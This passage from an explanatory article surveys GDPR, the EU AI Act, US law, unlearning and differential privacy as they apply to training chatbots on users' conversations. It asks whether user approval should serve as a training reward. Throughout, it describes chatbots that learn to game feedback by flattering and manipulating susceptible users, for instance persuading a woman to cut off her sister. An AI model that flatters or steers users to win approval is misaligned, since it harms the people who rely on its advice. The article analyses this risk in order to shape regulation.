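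A December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, sets out a general test and leaves regulators to judge each case. The opinion therefore didn't approve Meta's training, although Meta says it confirmed that the company's original approach was lawful.

Several other articles also apply to conversation data:

- **Article 9** bars companies from processing data about health, politics, religion or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another listed exception. People mention these things constantly in chats, and asking them not to, as OpenAI and xAI do, doesn't remove the problem.
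- **Article 21** lets people object to uses based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. For direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, the right to object is absolute.
- **Article 22** restricts fully automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects. It could apply to an automated loan refusal, but advice not to phone a sister would probably not count as such a decision.

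In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. The changes would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. They would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if removing it would take disproportionate effort.

Even if companies followed the GDPR perfectly, they could still train models to be better at steering people, because the regulation protects information about identifiable people. A model might learn, for example, that users who describe a quarrel generally like to hear that they are right, which is not information about anyone in particular.

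The AI Act deals more directly with steering. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

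Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, a system can fall under the first ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate people, for instance if it learned to game human feedback. But the guidelines make allowance for incidental manipulation if the developer has taken appropriate preventive measures. They don't treat loneliness as a vulnerability under the second ban, because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may still fall under the first. Negotiations in 2026 over amending the Act dealt mainly with delaying rules for high-risk systems and banning tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

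If a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings persuaded a user to cut off her sister, a regulator enforcing the bans on manipulation would have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique, that she would otherwise have decided differently, and that the harm was significant. A chat log alone could rarely prove all three. The bans apply to finished systems, not to the choice of training reward, so a company can train on user approval as long as the resulting system stays within the law.

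The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice that helps them comply lists harmful manipulation as one such risk, but describes it as aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. That description doesn't fit a chatbot that flatters one user in fifty about private matters.

### What American law covers

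The United States has no general federal privacy law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company breaks its promises about data. In 2021, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models as well as the users' photos used to train them. This remedy is powerful because deleting a model removes everything it has learned. But the FTC would find it much harder to accuse a company of deception if the company openly described its training.

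The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wants the FTC to use its powers against Meta. EPIC's *Letter calling for FTC oversight* argues that an existing order, which forbids Meta to misrepresent how well it protects users' privacy, covers Meta's chat-based advertising. Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but didn't disclose until October 2025 that it would use the chats for ads. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations.

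States have gone further in some areas. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to have their data deleted (section 1798.105 of the Civil Code) and to stop a company from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising (section 1798.120). Stopping sale and sharing doesn't stop the company from training its own models on the data. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Utah's HB 452 restricts the use of what people write to mental health chatbots to target ads at them. None of these laws regulates which behaviors a company rewards when it trains a model.

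### Deleting what a model has learned

Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training, but it doesn't change existing models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says a user's data will remain in models that have already been trained and in training runs already under way.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, but doing this for every deletion request is far too expensive. A developer could instead divide the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. Removing one person's data would then require retraining only one model, at about a twentieth of the cost, but each model would learn from much less data. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model no longer reproduces the unwanted material. Developers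 cannot easily verify that these methods have worked, and further training can sometimes bring the material back.

Even perfect unlearning of one person's conversations would have little effect on a model's general skill. If thousands of people have described similar quarrels, a model that unlearns one description would still have the pattern it learned from the others.

### Hiding who wrote a conversation

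Companies also remove names, addresses and other identifiers before training. This prevents some leaks, but a model can often still infer where people live from the remaining text, as the tests on Reddit comments showed. A user's sister may also recognise a quarrel the user described, even without the names.

Removing account identifiers can also make it harder to train a model to use someone's earlier chats to predict later ones, because the developer may no longer be able to tell which conversations come from the same user. This could limit one kind of user modelling, but the model could still learn from each conversation by itself, including how the user reacted to its answers.

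Developers can also separate memory from training. In the older Copilot app, users can refuse training and still have the chatbot remember them. OpenAI offers temporary chats that can draw on existing memories but don't create new ones and aren't used for training. These controls let people use a personalised chatbot without contributing to the shared model. They don't make personalisation safer, because the model that uses the memories has still learned from other users' data how to respond to people.

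### Limiting what one person can contribute

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a trained model. Let *D* be a training set and *D*′ the same set without any of one user's conversations. A training method *M* has user-level differential privacy if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

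and the same is true with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The probabilities come from randomness in the training. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore. If training without the woman's conversations has a 10% chance of producing a model that behaves in a particular way, including them can multiply that chance by at most *e* (about 2.72), raising it to 27%. Someone who started out 50% sure that her conversations were in the training set could become at most 73% sure after examining the model. With ε at 8, that person could become 99.97% sure, so the guarantee would be very weak.

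The strength of the protection also depends on what the guarantee covers. If ε is 0.1 for each conversation and the woman has had 200, the limit for all of them together can be as weak as ε = 20. Google's VaultGemma, a small model released in 2025, has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and one user could write many such sequences. The protection also makes the model less capable. Google described its performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

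A developer can achieve user-level privacy by calculating how each user's data would change the weights, capping the size of that change, and adding random noise to the total. Suppose a training step uses data from 10,000 people, each person's contribution is capped at 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. One person's contribution is hard to distinguish from the noise. But if data from 2% of the users changes the weights in the same direction, their contributions add up to as much as 200, or 50 times the standard deviation of the noise.

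Differential privacy is designed to hide what is peculiar to one person and keep what many people have in common. If 200 people who give similar clues reward flattery, a model can learn to flatter people who give those clues without retaining anything traceable to any one of them. Differential privacy also leaves the reward unchanged. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, which described the company's earlier plans for Copilot, gave the example of learning from an "aggregated set of thumbs up/thumbs down selections". Aggregating these selections can protect the people who made them, but the model still learns to produce whatever they approved of.

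Opting out has the same limit. Jin and colleagues improved a model's answers with conversations from only 1,268 people. If 99% of a service's one million users opted out, the company could still train on conversations from the other 10,000. The users who opted out would still talk to the model trained on those conversations.

Opting out could make the training data worse by raising the share of gameable users in it. If 2% of users are gameable and none of them opts out, while half of the others do, gameable users would make up 2 of every 51 remaining users, or about 4%. Nobody has published evidence on whether gameable users are less likely to opt out, but people who read privacy settings carefully may well differ from people who don't.

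### Matching controls to the three routes

The table shows how each control affects pooled training, memory and training with reward.

| Control | Pooled training | Memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of training | Keeps out one person's future chats, but general skill remains | Usually no effect | Ratings may still be used |
| Deleting chats | Prevents future use, but existing models don't change | Saved memories may need separate deletion | Existing models keep what they learned |
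| Removing identities | Makes it harder to trace or link chats | Can't be used fully, since memory has to belong to someone | No effect on what earns approval |
| User-level differential privacy | Limits one person's influence, but shared patterns remain | No effect | Limits one rater's influence, but shared tastes remain |
| Turning memory off | No effect | Removes stored facts | Removes some clues about whom to flatter |
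| GDPR right to object | Can keep out one person's data | Can stop some uses | Can keep out one person's ratings |
| AI Act bans | Apply only if the finished system causes or is likely to cause serious harm | Same | Same, and approval remains a legal reward |
| Barring approval as a reward | No effect | No effect | Removes the direct incentive to win approval |

Only the last control directly changes what a model is rewarded for, and no law described here requires it. Early drafts of California's SB 243 would have stopped companion chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards to increase engagement. Legislators dropped that provision, which covered rewards for users rather than the signals that train a model.

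### Should approval be allowed as a reward?

A complete ban on training with users' approval or engagement would remove the incentive behind the targeted flattery in the simulations, but it would also discard useful information. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong, and a repeated request can show that the model misunderstood. Users with minority tastes would lose a way to influence the model. Cursor would have to stop rewarding its coding model when programmers keep its edits, even though keeping them is reasonable evidence that they were good.

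Companies could also get around a ban on training with users' signals, such as thumbs-up ratings. Meta paid annotators to choose the more engaging reply, so it could still train for engagement under such a ban. A company could also train several versions without approval data, test them on users, and release the one that brings people back most often. To be effective, a ban would have to cover annotators' instructions and release decisions as well as the training reward.

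A narrower rule looks more promising. It would stop companies from using thumbs-up ratings, heart reactions or return visits as direct rewards in companionship and personal advice, where flattery is most tempting and mistakes are hardest to detect. Companies could still use corrections and results that they can check, such as whether code runs or a hotel booking exists. When Meta trained on heart reactions, they increased most in companionship and personal advice, so the rule would target the right area. It would be difficult to decide which conversations the rule covers, because a request for help with a work email can turn into a conversation about a marriage within two messages.

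The company could also ask for ratings later, such as by asking the woman a month after her conversation whether the advice had helped. This would reduce the reward for sympathy that she later regretted. But few people would answer, and the company would have to keep a record of each conversation until they did. Her answer could also mislead the company if the chatbot had persuaded her that her sister was selfish.

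Developers could also keep memories and user profiles out of reward training, so that a model couldn't learn to use them to identify people who reward flattery. This would lose some useful personalisation and protect users only partially, because a model could still identify these people from what they say in conversation.

Any of these rules would need enforcement. A regulator can read a company's privacy policy from outside, but it would need the training records to find out what a model was rewarded for. It could also require companies to test models before and after training and to report results for vulnerable users separately. These tests would reveal some of the harm from rewards that seem harmless, and companies could still use feedback that makes their models more accurate.
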